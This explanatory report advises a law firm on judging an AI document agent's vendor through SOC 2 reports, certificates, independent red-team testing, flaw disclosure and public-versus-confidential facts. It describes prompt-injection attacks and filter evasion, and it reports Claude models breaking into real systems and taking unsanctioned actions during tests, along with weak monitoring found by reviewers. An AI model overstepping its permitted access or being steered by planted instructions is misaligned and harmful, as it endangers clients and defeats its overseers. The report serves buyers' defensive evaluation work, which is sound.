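An auditor examines only the system that management described. If the vendor's description covers its web application but not the remote browser its agent uses, the opinion doesn't cover the browser either.

Suppliers are often outside the boundary too. Under the "carve-out" method, the vendor names a supplier and the controls it expects that supplier to have, but the auditor doesn't test those controls. The auditor examines only how the vendor monitors the supplier, for instance by reading the supplier's own SOC 2 report once a year. Under the less common "inclusive" method, the auditor tests the supplier's controls as well. The document agent's vendor probably carves out its cloud host and its language model provider, and the client's documents pass through both. To cover every company that handles the documents, the law firm also needs the model provider's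 report, which may carve out another cloud host.

The report also lists complementary user entity controls, which the vendor assumes its customers will carry out. For the document agent, the list might include "customers connect only accounts with appropriate access" and "customers review emails before approval". Those two lines leave the firm responsible for the 400 folders and for every wrong recipient. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) advises companies that as AI enters a process, reducing the risks may increasingly depend on controls that the customer's own people carry out. That is a concern because people in the approval experiments let through most of the dangerous commands they saw.

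KPMG's guidance is mainly about SOC 1, the related report on controls that affect customers' financial statements, but a law firm can use its questions too. KPMG suggests asking whether agents have their own user IDs or share a service account, and whether the report includes controls written specifically for agents or only general ones for the wider system.

A report also covers only a set period, so one for the year to September 2026 doesn't cover a connector that the vendor released that November. Vendors often fill the gap with a "bridge letter", in which management states that nothing important has changed, but no auditor checks this letter.

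### A clean report on a risky agent

Imagine that the document agent's vendor has a clean Type 2 report covering security and confidentiality. Three of its controls look relevant to the agent's permissions:

| The vendor's control | What the auditor found | What the firm still faces |
|---|---|---|
| Customers accept each connection on a screen that lists its scopes | All 25 sampled connections had a recorded acceptance | The "send mail" scope lets the agent email anyone |
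| The vendor revokes a customer's tokens within 24 hours of a request | The vendor met the deadline in all 25 sampled cases | An agent that acts every five seconds could act 17,280 more times |
| An outside company tests the product for weaknesses each year, and the vendor fixes what it finds | The test took place, and the vendor fixed every finding | The testers attacked the website and never hid an instruction in a document |

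The vendor chose controls that don't address the law firm's questions. Every statement in the middle column is true, and the auditor may have done careful work, but nobody asked whether the scope was wider than the task, whether 24 hours was too slow, or what the penetration testers had tried.

The auditor judges whether the vendor's controls are suitable for meeting the criteria, partly by comparing them with the commitments the vendor has made to its customers. If the contract promises that the agent will email only recipients the customer has approved, the auditor will find it much harder to pass a system that can email anyone. If the contract promises only "industry-standard security", almost any sensible set of controls will be enough. The firm can therefore influence later reports through the promises it asks for in the contract.

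### What the report does establish

The same report could be very good evidence about the token store. Because the Drift thieves used stolen tokens, a customer would want to know how many employees could open that store, whether they needed a second factor to sign in, and how quickly someone who left the company lost access. An accounting firm can inspect the access list, compare it with personnel records and check the dates, none of which the law firm can do from outside.

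In 2022, the AICPA revised its "points of focus", which are notes on what a control might cover. According to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, the additions include immediately cutting off departed remote workers' access, keeping accurate data flow diagrams, and preventing people from approving or testing their own changes.

The rule that a second person must review changes is particularly useful for agents. Without it, one engineer could remove the recipient check from the harness in an update. A Type 2 report that covers changes to the harness gives some assurance that a second person reviewed them. It doesn't show that the reviewer understood the effect on permissions, but it is still evidence that a review took place, which a demonstration of the agent or a published red-team result wouldn't provide.

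### The criteria are under revision for AI

SOC 2 examinations still use criteria from 2017, with the 2022 points of focus. In a news release on 28 October 2026 (carried by Targeted News Service), the AICPA asked for comments on a replacement. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft has new points of focus on subjects including AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning and automated decisions. Comments close on 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the draft, it will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though vendors may adopt it early.

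So it would be premature to say that SOC 2 now covers AI agents. A vendor that waits for the deadline and then has an auditor examine all of 2028 would have nothing to show buyers until early 2029.

Even then, a new point of focus on prompt manipulation won't oblige every vendor to have a control for it. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, drawing on the AICPA's guide, says that a vendor's controls don't have to address every point as long as they materially meet the criteria. Wolf & Company, by contrast, describes the 2022 points as introducing "new control requirements", which makes them sound compulsory. Under the approach Baker Tilly describes, an auditor could give a clean opinion to an agent vendor that had no specific control against hidden instructions, if the auditor decided that its other controls were enough. The law firm should look for the control itself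 and not rely on the edition of the criteria.

*AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the AICPA is also seeking comments on a second proposal, which could be just as important and covers the rules for how a company describes its system. Since the auditor examines what the description covers, a rule requiring vendors to list their agents' tools, scopes and model suppliers would help buyers more than another general point about AI governance. Anyone who wants such a rule can ask for it while the AICPA is taking comments.

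### Doubts about fast, cheap reports

All of this assumes that the auditor did the work, and some accountants worry that this isn't always so. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* describes dozens of software vendors that sell tools for preparing SOC 2 reports. Some promise "compliance" within weeks or even hours, though SOC 2 examinations don't use that term. Most of these vendors can't sign a report because they aren't accounting firms, so they send customers to accounting firms in their networks. The worried accountants fear that a few small firms then sign very large numbers of reports, using the same template for each.

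Terry O'Brien, a director at the assessment firm Schellman, told the journal that you can compare any five of these reports and find them identical except for the client's logo. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group, said speed may come at the expense of quality and objectivity. A rushed auditor may also rely too much on inquiry, which means asking the vendor whether a control works and recording the answer.

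Most of the critics the journal quotes work for established firms that compete with the cheap ones, and none of them gives a count of bad reports. RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026), a press release from another company in this market, goes further, comparing the trade to the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal. The tool vendors reply that they make SOC 2 cheaper and more accessible.

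The vendors have a point about the tools. Software that connects to a company's systems can collect evidence directly, instead of relying on screenshots that staff choose and send. It could also check all of a year's access requests, where a person would sample 25. The more serious problem is that an accounting firm has a strong reason not to find anything wrong if it gets most of its work from one tool vendor and that vendor has already promised the client a quick and favourable result.

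The AICPA's response has been limited. Its Peer Review Board has issued SOC 2 guidance for the accountants who check other firms' work, according to the Journal of Accountancy. It is also exploring a "SOC Quality Center" whose membership could serve as a badge for firms. Until something like that exists, a buyer has to judge the auditor as well as the vendor.

### ISO certificates, the Cloud Security Alliance and AIUC-1

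Vendors often list other certificates next to SOC 2. They differ most in whether anyone tries out the agent.

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Who does it | Does anyone test the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Controls that the vendor chose, against the AICPA's criteria | An accounting firm | Only if one of the controls requires it |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How the company manages information security | A certification body | No |
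| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the company manages its AI systems | A certification body | No |
| Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI | The vendor's answers to a questionnaire; the higher level adds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The vendor, then a certification body | No |
| AIUC-1 | A named agent product and the controls around it | An accredited auditor | Yes |

The two ISO standards cover management systems, meaning a company's policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal checks. To get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the document agent's vendor would have to identify the risks of its AI, decide what to do about them and review the results. An auditor could confirm that the vendor had listed prompt injection as a risk and made someone responsible for it, but would not test whether the agent followed an instruction planted in a folder.

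An advantage of ISO certificates for a buyer worried about weak auditors is that accreditation bodies check the certifiers. According to Sensiba, which sells several of these assessments, the US accreditation body ANAB accredited its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier in September 2024. A buyer can ask whether the certificate's issuer is accredited. An ISO certificate may cover only one office or product line, so the buyer should also read the scope statement.

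AIUC-1 comes closest to what the law firm needs. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) created this standard for the security, safety and reliability of agents. Fieldguide (2026), which sells audit software, reports that its certification involved thousands of adversarial scenarios and that testing happens at least quarterly. KPMG (2026) announced in August that its agent product aIQ Capture had gone through more than 900 technical tests, including prompt injection attacks. A KPMG executive told CFO Dive that the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities.

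That is much more than a SOC 2 report would contain about hidden instructions, but the 900 tests also covered hallucinations, unsafe content and other subjects. If 150 of them were injection attempts and every one failed, the success rate for such attacks could still be about 2%. "No critical or major vulnerabilities" is also consistent with successful attempts that the testers rated as minor. Sending one client's summary to another client may be a disaster for a law firm, even if the testers would rate it as minor. The firm needs the same details as for any other red-team result.

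An AIUC-1 certificate also covers only one product. KPMG's covers aIQ Capture and is not evidence about KPMG's other agents. AIUC updates the standard quarterly, so two vendors with AIUC-1 certificates may have met different versions.

### Who profits

In SOC 2 and the ISO schemes, the vendor chooses and pays the assessor. An assessor known for strictness may lose clients to a more lenient one. Professional standards, peer review and accreditation exist largely to counter this incentive to be lenient.

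AIUC, the company behind the standard, is in a less usual position. It sells certification, auditing and insurance for agents, according to a press release from Schellman, the standard's first accredited auditor. AIUC can therefore earn money both from certifying an agent and from insuring it.

The case for this arrangement is that an insurer loses money when it approves a dangerous agent. Neely (2026) argues in *AIUC $40m*, a consultant's note on the company's $40 million funding round, that "the premium becomes the audit". An underwriter that has to pay for data leaks has a better reason to look for them than an auditor on a fixed fee, but how much better depends on the policy. If the insurer excludes prompt injection or caps its payments at a low figure, it risks little by issuing the certificate. The insurance may also compensate the vendor but not the law firm's client whose papers leaked.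 Neely's advice to ask what the insurer excluded seems right.

The AICPA and AIUC have announced a joint certification, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It is still in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027. If it succeeds, the AICPA, which writes the SOC 2 criteria, will also have a stake in a related product. That could bring accountants' discipline to agent testing, but it could also make the AICPA less keen to add agent tests to SOC 2 itself.

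Even people inside the trade are uneasy about how little oversight AI auditors have. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion piece for *Fortune* on the White House's AI accord, Schellman's chief executive asks who audits the AI auditors. The piece discloses that Schellman sells the kind of accredited assurance under discussion.

### How much should a certificate count?

The best argument for certificates is that most buyers can't do better. A ten-lawyer firm has no one who could read the vendor's access lists, and the vendor couldn't let thousands of customers inspect them. One examination serves all of them. The assessor signs a professional opinion, comes back the next year, and sees things that no outside test would reveal. A minimum that every vendor has to meet also removes some of the worst products, such as one whose token store former employees can still open. Seen this way,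 a law firm that complains that SOC 2 doesn't measure prompt injection is asking it to do something it wasn't designed to do.

The opposing argument is that buyers treat certificates as an answer rather than a minimum. A partner who asks whether an agent is safe to connect and receives a SOC 2 report has learned about the company that runs the agent, but may not notice that the question is still unanswered. Under the heading "AI Certifications ≠ Assurance over AI risks", KPMG warns that vendors' AI certificates generally don't address the specific process risks that matter for financial reporting. KPMG later advertised its own AIUC-1 certificate. That is consistent with its guidance, where it also describes such certificates as useful for assessing risk, but someone who read only the press release would not see the warning.

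The second argument is stronger for agents than for ordinary software. A payroll program's reviewed code does the same thing every time, so the company's controls are closely connected to the product's behaviour. But an agent can do something harmful even when every control at the vendor works as described. A certificate should therefore count for a lot on questions about staff, stored tokens and updates, but for very little on how the agent will respond to a hostile document.

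SOC 2 reports could provide stronger evidence if vendors chose better controls. The document agent's vendor could add "the connector rejects any recipient who isn't on the customer's list" or "no call succeeds more than five minutes after a customer disconnects", and the auditor would test those statements like any others. Vendors can also commission a "SOC 2+" examination, in which the auditor reports on additional criteria. A large customer could ask for either before it renews its contract. The customer would still want to know whose records the auditor used. If the only evidence for the recipient limit is the harness's own log, that log may be incomplete even though the auditor signed the report.

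### Reading a report in half an hour

SOC 2 reports can run to a hundred pages or more, and much of the text is routine. For the document agent, the firm could read one in this order:

1. Check the type, the period and the categories. A Type 1 report, or one that ended a year ago, gives little evidence of how the controls work now.
2. Look up the accounting firm. The Journal of Accountancy suggests asking about its size, its experience, its peer review results and how it keeps its independence.
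3. Read the opinion. If it is qualified, find out which criterion the vendor failed to meet.
4. Search the system description for the agent by name, then for its connectors and the place where the vendor stores tokens. If they are missing, the report may be about another product.
5. List the carved-out suppliers and ask for their reports, starting with the model provider.
6. Copy out the controls that the vendor leaves to its customers, and give each one to a named person at the firm. If nobody can do it, the vendor's control may not work for this firm.
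7. Read the tests of the controls over tokens, staff access and updates. "Inquired of management" is the weakest kind of test if it stands alone. Inspecting records or repeating the procedure is better.
8. Read every exception, along with management's response. One late removal of a departed employee's account may be minor, unless the account could open the token store.
9. Search for "prompt", "scope" and "revoke". If none of them turns up a relevant control, the firm should put those questions to the vendor separately and run its own tests.

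## Independent testing: access, flaw reporting and changes after the test

A SOC 2 auditor tests the controls that the vendor chose. Someone who attacks the document agent, or tries to use it after access should have ended, can find faults that no control covers. Vendors often call such tests "independent". To judge whether a test was independent, a buyer needs to know who chose what to test, who paid, who may publish the results, and who holds the records.

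| Tester | Who chooses the tests | Who pays | Who may publish | Who holds the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's own team | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor |
| A hired firm | The firm, within limits the vendor agrees to | The vendor | Usually the vendor | Both, depending on the contract |
| A bug bounty researcher | The researcher, within the programme's rules | The vendor, for each accepted flaw | The researcher, often only after a fix or with the vendor's consent | Both |
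| A government institute | The institute | Taxpayers | The institute, within any agreement with the vendor | The institute |
| An unpaid researcher | The researcher | Nobody, or the researcher's employer | The researcher, at some legal risk | The researcher |

These arrangements are typical, but a contract can change them. For example, a hired firm that is allowed to publish whatever it finds is more independent than a bounty researcher who has to stay silent.

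The vendor's own team knows the product best and can test it before release, but it can overlook its own records. After Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company noticed the omission only while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

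A government institute can publish bad news about a model before its vendor does. On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in its tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published more than two months later, reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, a practice it has since stopped. Anyone testing an email agent should likewise restrict it to addresses they own.

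Financial dependence is the hardest problem to remove. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, although it says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also earns money helping businesses deploy AI, so it has reasons besides the fee to stay on good terms with AI developers.

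The table doesn't cover personal ties. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, partly because METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. The second point seems stronger to me for a buyer's purposes, since a buyer can allow for friendships when reading METR's findings, but METR can't publish findings from access that has ended.

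METR has shown some willingness to disagree in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What each level of access can settle

Independence matters little if the tester can't see enough. A tester of the document agent might have any of four levels of access, each including the ones above it:

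| Access | Scope | Revocation | Logging | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public product | Whether a forbidden action succeeds | Whether the product stops working after "disconnect" | Almost nothing | Whether a particular attack works |
| A test account, with the vendor's log and the mail and file services' logs | What the test account can reach through those services | How long calls keep succeeding | Whether the log matches a known set of actions | How often the tester's attacks cause harm |
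| Configuration and policy code | What should enforce each limit | Which tokens each button should cancel | Which events the harness should record | Which limits should hold when the model is deceived |
| Source code and internal records | Whether staff or other software can bypass a limit | Whether copies of tokens or data remain | Whether entries went missing for real customers | Which known attacks still work |

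Testers can disprove a vendor's claim with only the public product, but as in the scope tests, a refusal doesn't show what stopped the agent. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty with chatbots, where a filter, the model or the user interface might have blocked a reply.

Reading the policy code resolves that and covers cases nobody thought to test. For example, a reviewer could quickly spot a line that checks only the end of an address and would therefore accept "notclient.com" as "client.com". But the code shows what should happen, so the tester still has to check that the product runs it. Most buyers would probably do best with the second level plus the policy code for the few limits they care about most. The fourth level is realistic only for a regulator, a very large customer or an evaluator who works for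 many buyers at once.

Evaluators need skill as well as access. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, stressed evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### When the reviewer sees more than the public

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models and kept a fuller version private. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that section for METR using the private version. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally skilled reviewer with only the public version would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

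The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's written report, so Anthropic had selected what they saw. It could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither. For the document agent, the equivalent would be a consultant who reads the vendor's confidential security paper but none of its logs.

Anthropic changed the terms in October, giving six METR employees access comparable to that of its own staff and letting them publish without a veto, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information evaluators see could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so they share their reasoned conclusions instead of the information itself.

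METR published the first large result on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR saw far more than before, but readers could check only a small part of the evidence for its conclusions.

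The agreement lets METR disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A law firm that commissions a test of its document agent can ask for the same term. Without it, the firm might not know whether a report is short because the tester found little or because the vendor removed a lot.

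### What stops outsiders

A firm that plants a hidden instruction in a test folder may be breaking the vendor's terms of service. Longpre and colleagues examined seven AI companies' policies in early 2024 and found that the terms of popular systems prohibited much of the research that had exposed those systems' flaws. The companies could close a researcher's account without explanation, and some could sue.

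OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have reportedly suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its image generator reproduced existing works. A suspension also ends the research, because nobody can test a closed product without an account.

In the US, a company could sue a security researcher under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a copyright law against bypassing technical protections. The Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not bring charges over good-faith security research, but this doesn't prevent a private lawsuit.

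Longpre and colleagues also reported that these risks lead some researchers to choose harmless topics over tool use or more dangerous attacks, or to share their findings only with friends. This evidence comes from informal discussions among people who had decided to do the research anyway, so it leaves out anyone the risks deterred completely and can't show how common the problem is.

A test of the document agent also uses a mail service and perhaps an outside MCP server, and the agent's vendor can't waive those companies' terms. Unlike an unpaid researcher, a buyer can negotiate. Before running any of the tests described so far, the firm should get written permission that names the test accounts, the kinds of attack and the right to share results with its clients and insurer.

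### A safe harbour for researchers

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies voluntarily offer researchers two safe harbours. Under the legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules. The researchers must report flaws promptly, avoid other people's data and keep details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days. Under the technical safe harbour, the company tries not to suspend researchers' accounts and offers an appeal when it does.

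Longpre and colleagues would make protection depend on what a person did, which a company or court can examine afterwards. An attacker who stole a client's documents would have no protection, even if they claimed to be a researcher. This works well for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for suspensions, because an automatic filter has to act at once. They therefore suggest letting universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance, but acknowledge that companies might pick only a few partners and leave out their critics.

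In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over what counted as good faith, which left researchers relying on the companies' goodwill.

A second paper by Longpre and many co-authors, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that accept more than traditional security bugs, and a shared centre that would pass each report to every company affected. A hidden instruction that works against the document agent may also work against other vendors' products that use the same model. Today, a researcher would have to find and contact each vendor separately.

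Companies have adopted parts of this. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing a draft of the 2024 paper, though Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. Google opened a separate bug bounty for its AI products in October 2025. It covered hidden instructions that change a victim's account or leak data, but not jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its safety rules. Many agents in the AI Agent Index have a bounty or another reporting channel, but these don't protect a researcher from a lawsuit or a ban.

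Anthropic's largest recent step has been to give evaluators it chooses much deeper access. Longpre and colleagues had argued that such programmes can't replace open research, because the company decides who takes part. As a chosen evaluator, METR can read internal records that other researchers can't see, but thousands of unpaid researchers will try things that six people wouldn't think of.

The shared centre is the part with the least visible progress. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents to a US government request for comments on agent security wanted the government to help with information-sharing and standards.

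### Why an injection flaw is hard to number and patch

A CVE number lets everyone check whether they have fixed the same flaw. CVE numbers work best when a flaw affects a specific version of a product, can be reproduced reliably and can be fixed with an update.

A successful prompt injection may meet none of these conditions. Suppose a planted sentence makes the document agent email a stranger in 5 of 100 attempts. The vendor trains the model against it, and the researcher tests it again. If the flaw were unchanged, it would have a 60% chance (0.95^10) of not appearing in ten attempts and about a 0.6% chance of not appearing in 100. So 100 clean attempts are good evidence that this sentence no longer works, but they provide little evidence about other sentences an attacker might write.

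It can also be unclear who should fix the flaw. The Frontier Model Forum points out that model developers, companies that deploy agents, tool providers and users each control different layers. The developer could train the model to resist the sentence, the agent's vendor could restrict recipients, and the law firm could do the same at its gateway, so each could reasonably expect another to act.

Hosted products also have no version for customers to update, which is partly why Microsoft assigned no CVE to the Copilot logging flaw.

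Some injection attacks do fit the CVE system. EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw that let attackers take data, received a CVE number. It depended on a specific route out of the product, which Microsoft could close even if the model could still be deceived. Vendors could handle other flaws the same way by assigning a CVE number to the missing limit, such as "the connector accepts any recipient", and separately measuring the risk that the model is deceived. A useful report on that risk would give the exact text used in the attack, the configuration, the number of attempts and successes, and what the agent did.

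### When the tested product changes

If the firm tests its document agent in November and the vendor replaces the model in December, the new model may resist hidden instructions better but be more willing to create public links. A change to the standing instructions, a tool's description or a default setting can also make the November result out of date, even if the product's name and appearance stay the same. Vendors often release updates to some customers first, so the firm's test account might not match its real one.

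A buyer can look for four kinds of evidence that the tested product is still the one in use:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it fails to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Version identifiers | Which version the vendor reports for each run | That the label is accurate, or covers the instructions, tools and settings |
| Change notices | Which changes the vendor thought worth announcing | That it announced every change affecting permissions |
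| Repeat tests | That the tested behaviour is still the same | Anything about untested behaviour, or about the time between tests |
| Hardware-backed proof | Which software a particular machine loaded | That the software is safe, or that every part of the agent runs on that machine |

Version identifiers take little work to record, and the firm should ask for them first. A single number such as "3.2" isn't enough if the vendor can change the standing instructions without changing it. A better record would include separate identifiers for the model, harness, instructions, tool definitions and policy with every run. The firm could then identify which emails the agent sent after a change.

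Repeat tests don't depend on the vendor's honesty. The firm could run 20 harmless injection attempts every week. If an update made the agent obey 10% of them, and the attempts were independent, one week's tests would have an 88% chance of catching the change. A rise to only 1% would probably go unnoticed for weeks.

Hardware-backed proof relies on a chip that holds a secret key. When the machine starts, the chip records a fingerprint of the software the machine loads and signs the fingerprint with that key. The firm, or an evaluator acting for it, compares this with the fingerprint of the reviewed version. Engineers call this "remote attestation", which is different from an auditor's attestation. The fingerprint is useful only if someone has reviewed that exact software, and it may not include instructions or settings that load later. An outside MCP server would need its own proof. The firm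 also has to trust the chip's maker and anyone with physical access to the machine.

Cryptography can identify the model without special hardware. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and academic collaborators, lets a provider publish a commitment to a model, which works like a fingerprint, and then prove that this model produced a given reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes it as protection against a service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, or an attacker who changes the reply on its way to the user. If an evaluator and the law firm check replies against the same commitment, the firm knows that the evaluator tested the same model the firm is using.

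*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the proofs add an overhead of about 72 times per graphics processor, rising to about 94 times under the heaviest load. Checking a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens took about 17 seconds. Anthropic doesn't promise that the published paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code all match.

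The firm could demand proofs for a random sample of replies, choosing each one only after receiving it. Checking one reply in 1,000 would add an average of about 7% to the computing needed. Thirty checks would have a 96% chance of exposing a vendor that used a different model for a tenth of its replies. But even a perfect proof would cover only the model, so it wouldn't show whether the harness had dropped the recipient check or the connector had gained a new scope.

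The firm therefore still has to repeat its own tests, though a vendor that identifies what changed can save it from repeating all of them:

| What changed | What the firm should test again |
|---|---|
| The model or standing instructions | Prompt injection, and any approval or limit that a model enforces |
| The harness | Approval, recipient limits and the match between logs |
| A connector or its tokens | Forbidden actions and the delay after revocation |
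| A tool or its description | Scope, and whether the product asks for approval again |
| A default setting | The firm's own configuration, then whatever the setting controls |

If the vendor announces only "improvements and bug fixes", the firm has to assume that any of these may have changed.

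## Which facts should be public, confidential or required by law

A vendor willing to answer every question so far would still have to decide who should see the answers. It could state on its website the longest delay before a revocation takes effect, but it probably shouldn't publish the text of an attack that still works.

### The case for publishing, and the objections

The argument for public disclosure has four premises: buyers can't inspect the product, the facts would change their decisions, competition would reward vendors with good answers, and outsiders would catch false ones.

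The law firm can run its own tests on the product, and a large customer can get confidential answers before it signs. But a few tests can't establish the longest possible revocation delay, and neither a ten-lawyer firm comparing six products nor the client whose papers are in the folder sees the confidential answers.

Critics of disclosure rules also expect box-ticking. They have a point, since the entries in the AI Agent Index averaged only 14 words, and a vendor that answers "yes" to "Do you support human oversight?" tells buyers nothing useful. Each question should therefore come with a decision that depends on the answer, and questions that wouldn't change anyone's decision can be dropped. For example, if the document agent can email anyone, the firm adds a rule at its mail gateway. If a token works for 28 hours after revocation, the firm gives the agent an account that the firm can disable.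 *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a NIST draft (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), similarly recommends focusing on what readers will want to act on.

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out a theoretical basis for the premise about competition. Suppose four vendors' tokens keep working for one minute, five minutes, an hour and 28 hours after revocation. If none of the vendors publishes its delay, a buyer might assume that each has the average delay, about seven hours. The one-minute vendor then gains by publishing. That raises the average for the other three to almost ten hours, so the five-minute vendor publishes too, and then the one-hour vendor. Buyers can then infer that the vendor that hasn't published has the longest delay.

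This hasn't happened with agents. More than half of the Index's safety fields were empty. The theory assumes that buyers notice what vendors leave out, that publishing costs little and that false statements get caught. If nobody checks, a vendor that truthfully says revocation takes five minutes loses customers to one that falsely advertises "instant" revocation. I think this is the best reason to require a minimum set of facts from every vendor instead of waiting for competition to produce them.

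Industry groups mostly don't want binding rules. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, told NIST that overly prescriptive or blanket rules could hold back useful agents without meaningfully improving privacy or security. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a summary of more than 80 comments to NIST, lists several other trade groups that asked for voluntary guidance. One of them, ACT, warned that rules written for giant companies would lock out small developers.

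The answer to ACT depends on the fact being disclosed. A small vendor already knows its scopes, defaults and log fields and has to explain them to customers anyway. If 60 customers each send a three-hour questionnaire, a public page that takes 40 hours to write could save the vendor 140 hours, provided the customers accept it instead. But a serious red-team test may cost as much for a vendor with ten customers as for one with 10,000. A fair rule would require every vendor to publish what it already knows, and require expensive tests only for agents that can do a lot of damage. A small vendor that has not yet run an adaptive test could say so.

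Outsiders can catch a false statement only if they can read it. The security firm ERNW could compare its measurements with Microsoft's 15-minute limit because Microsoft had published the limit. The main objection to publishing such statements is that attackers can read them too. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) asked which disclosures could create new vulnerabilities if they became mandatory or public.

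### What stays safe when an attacker knows it

In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured the whole system except the key. Many people use the same design, so it will probably leak, and an army can change a key much faster than a design.

Some of an agent's limits pass this test. If the firm's gateway rejects every recipient except the client, an attacker who knows the rule still can't make the agent email anyone else. The access tokens are the equivalent of the key and would stay confidential.

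A filter that looks for hidden instructions is weaker if its rules are public, because an attacker who has them can reword an instruction in private until the filter misses it. Secrecy helps less if the attacker can make many attempts and see the results. The vendor can reasonably keep the rules secret, but buyers should know that the filter's protection partly depends on this secrecy.

Trade secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold information about permissions than about training data. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked NIST to reconsider some fields in an earlier outline of its documentation templates for datasets and models because they could be too sensitive. A description of the training data might help a competitor, but permissions describe what the product does in the customer's own accounts, and anyone who connects it sees the requested scopes on the consent screen. A vendor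 might prefer not to name its model supplier, but at least its customers need the name because their documents pass through that supplier.

### Three tiers

Amironesei and Dunietz expect public documents to be less complete than those for customers or regulators. For an agent's permissions, the facts could be divided like this:

| Who sees them | Facts | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Scopes and defaults; whether code or a model enforces each limit; what switches approval off; the longest revocation delay; what the logs omit; attack success rates, with the attacker's budget | Buyers need them to compare products, and an attacker could learn many of them by using the product |
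| Buyers, under confidentiality | The SOC 2 report; full test reports on fixed flaws; policy code for the most important limits; how the vendor stores tokens; warnings about unfixed flaws | They help a customer protect its own accounts, but could also help someone plan an attack |
| Regulators and appointed evaluators | Working attacks on unfixed flaws; filter rules; source code; incident records from all customers | One leak could harm many customers, or expose their data |

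Confidentiality agreements don't keep a fact secret for long if many customers have it. If each of 500 customers has a 0.5% chance of leaking a document, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 92%. A vendor should therefore send customers only what it could tolerate becoming public a few months later.

If vendors show facts only to a regulator, buyers can't use them. The regulator should at least publish its conclusion and say whether it depended on confidential evidence. Governments have started to ask for this kind of access to models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that a US order signed in June seeks a month of access to advanced models before publication, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

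### Facts that are hard to place

Suppose testers find a sentence that makes the document agent email a folder to a stranger, and the vendor has no fix. Publishing the sentence would let anyone use it, but if the vendor tells nobody, the law firm will leave automatic sending on without restricting recipients at its gateway. The vendor should immediately tell every customer what the attack can do and how to block it, but give the exact text only to people who need to reproduce it. If attackers are already using the sentence, secrecy protects very little, and the vendor should also warn the public.

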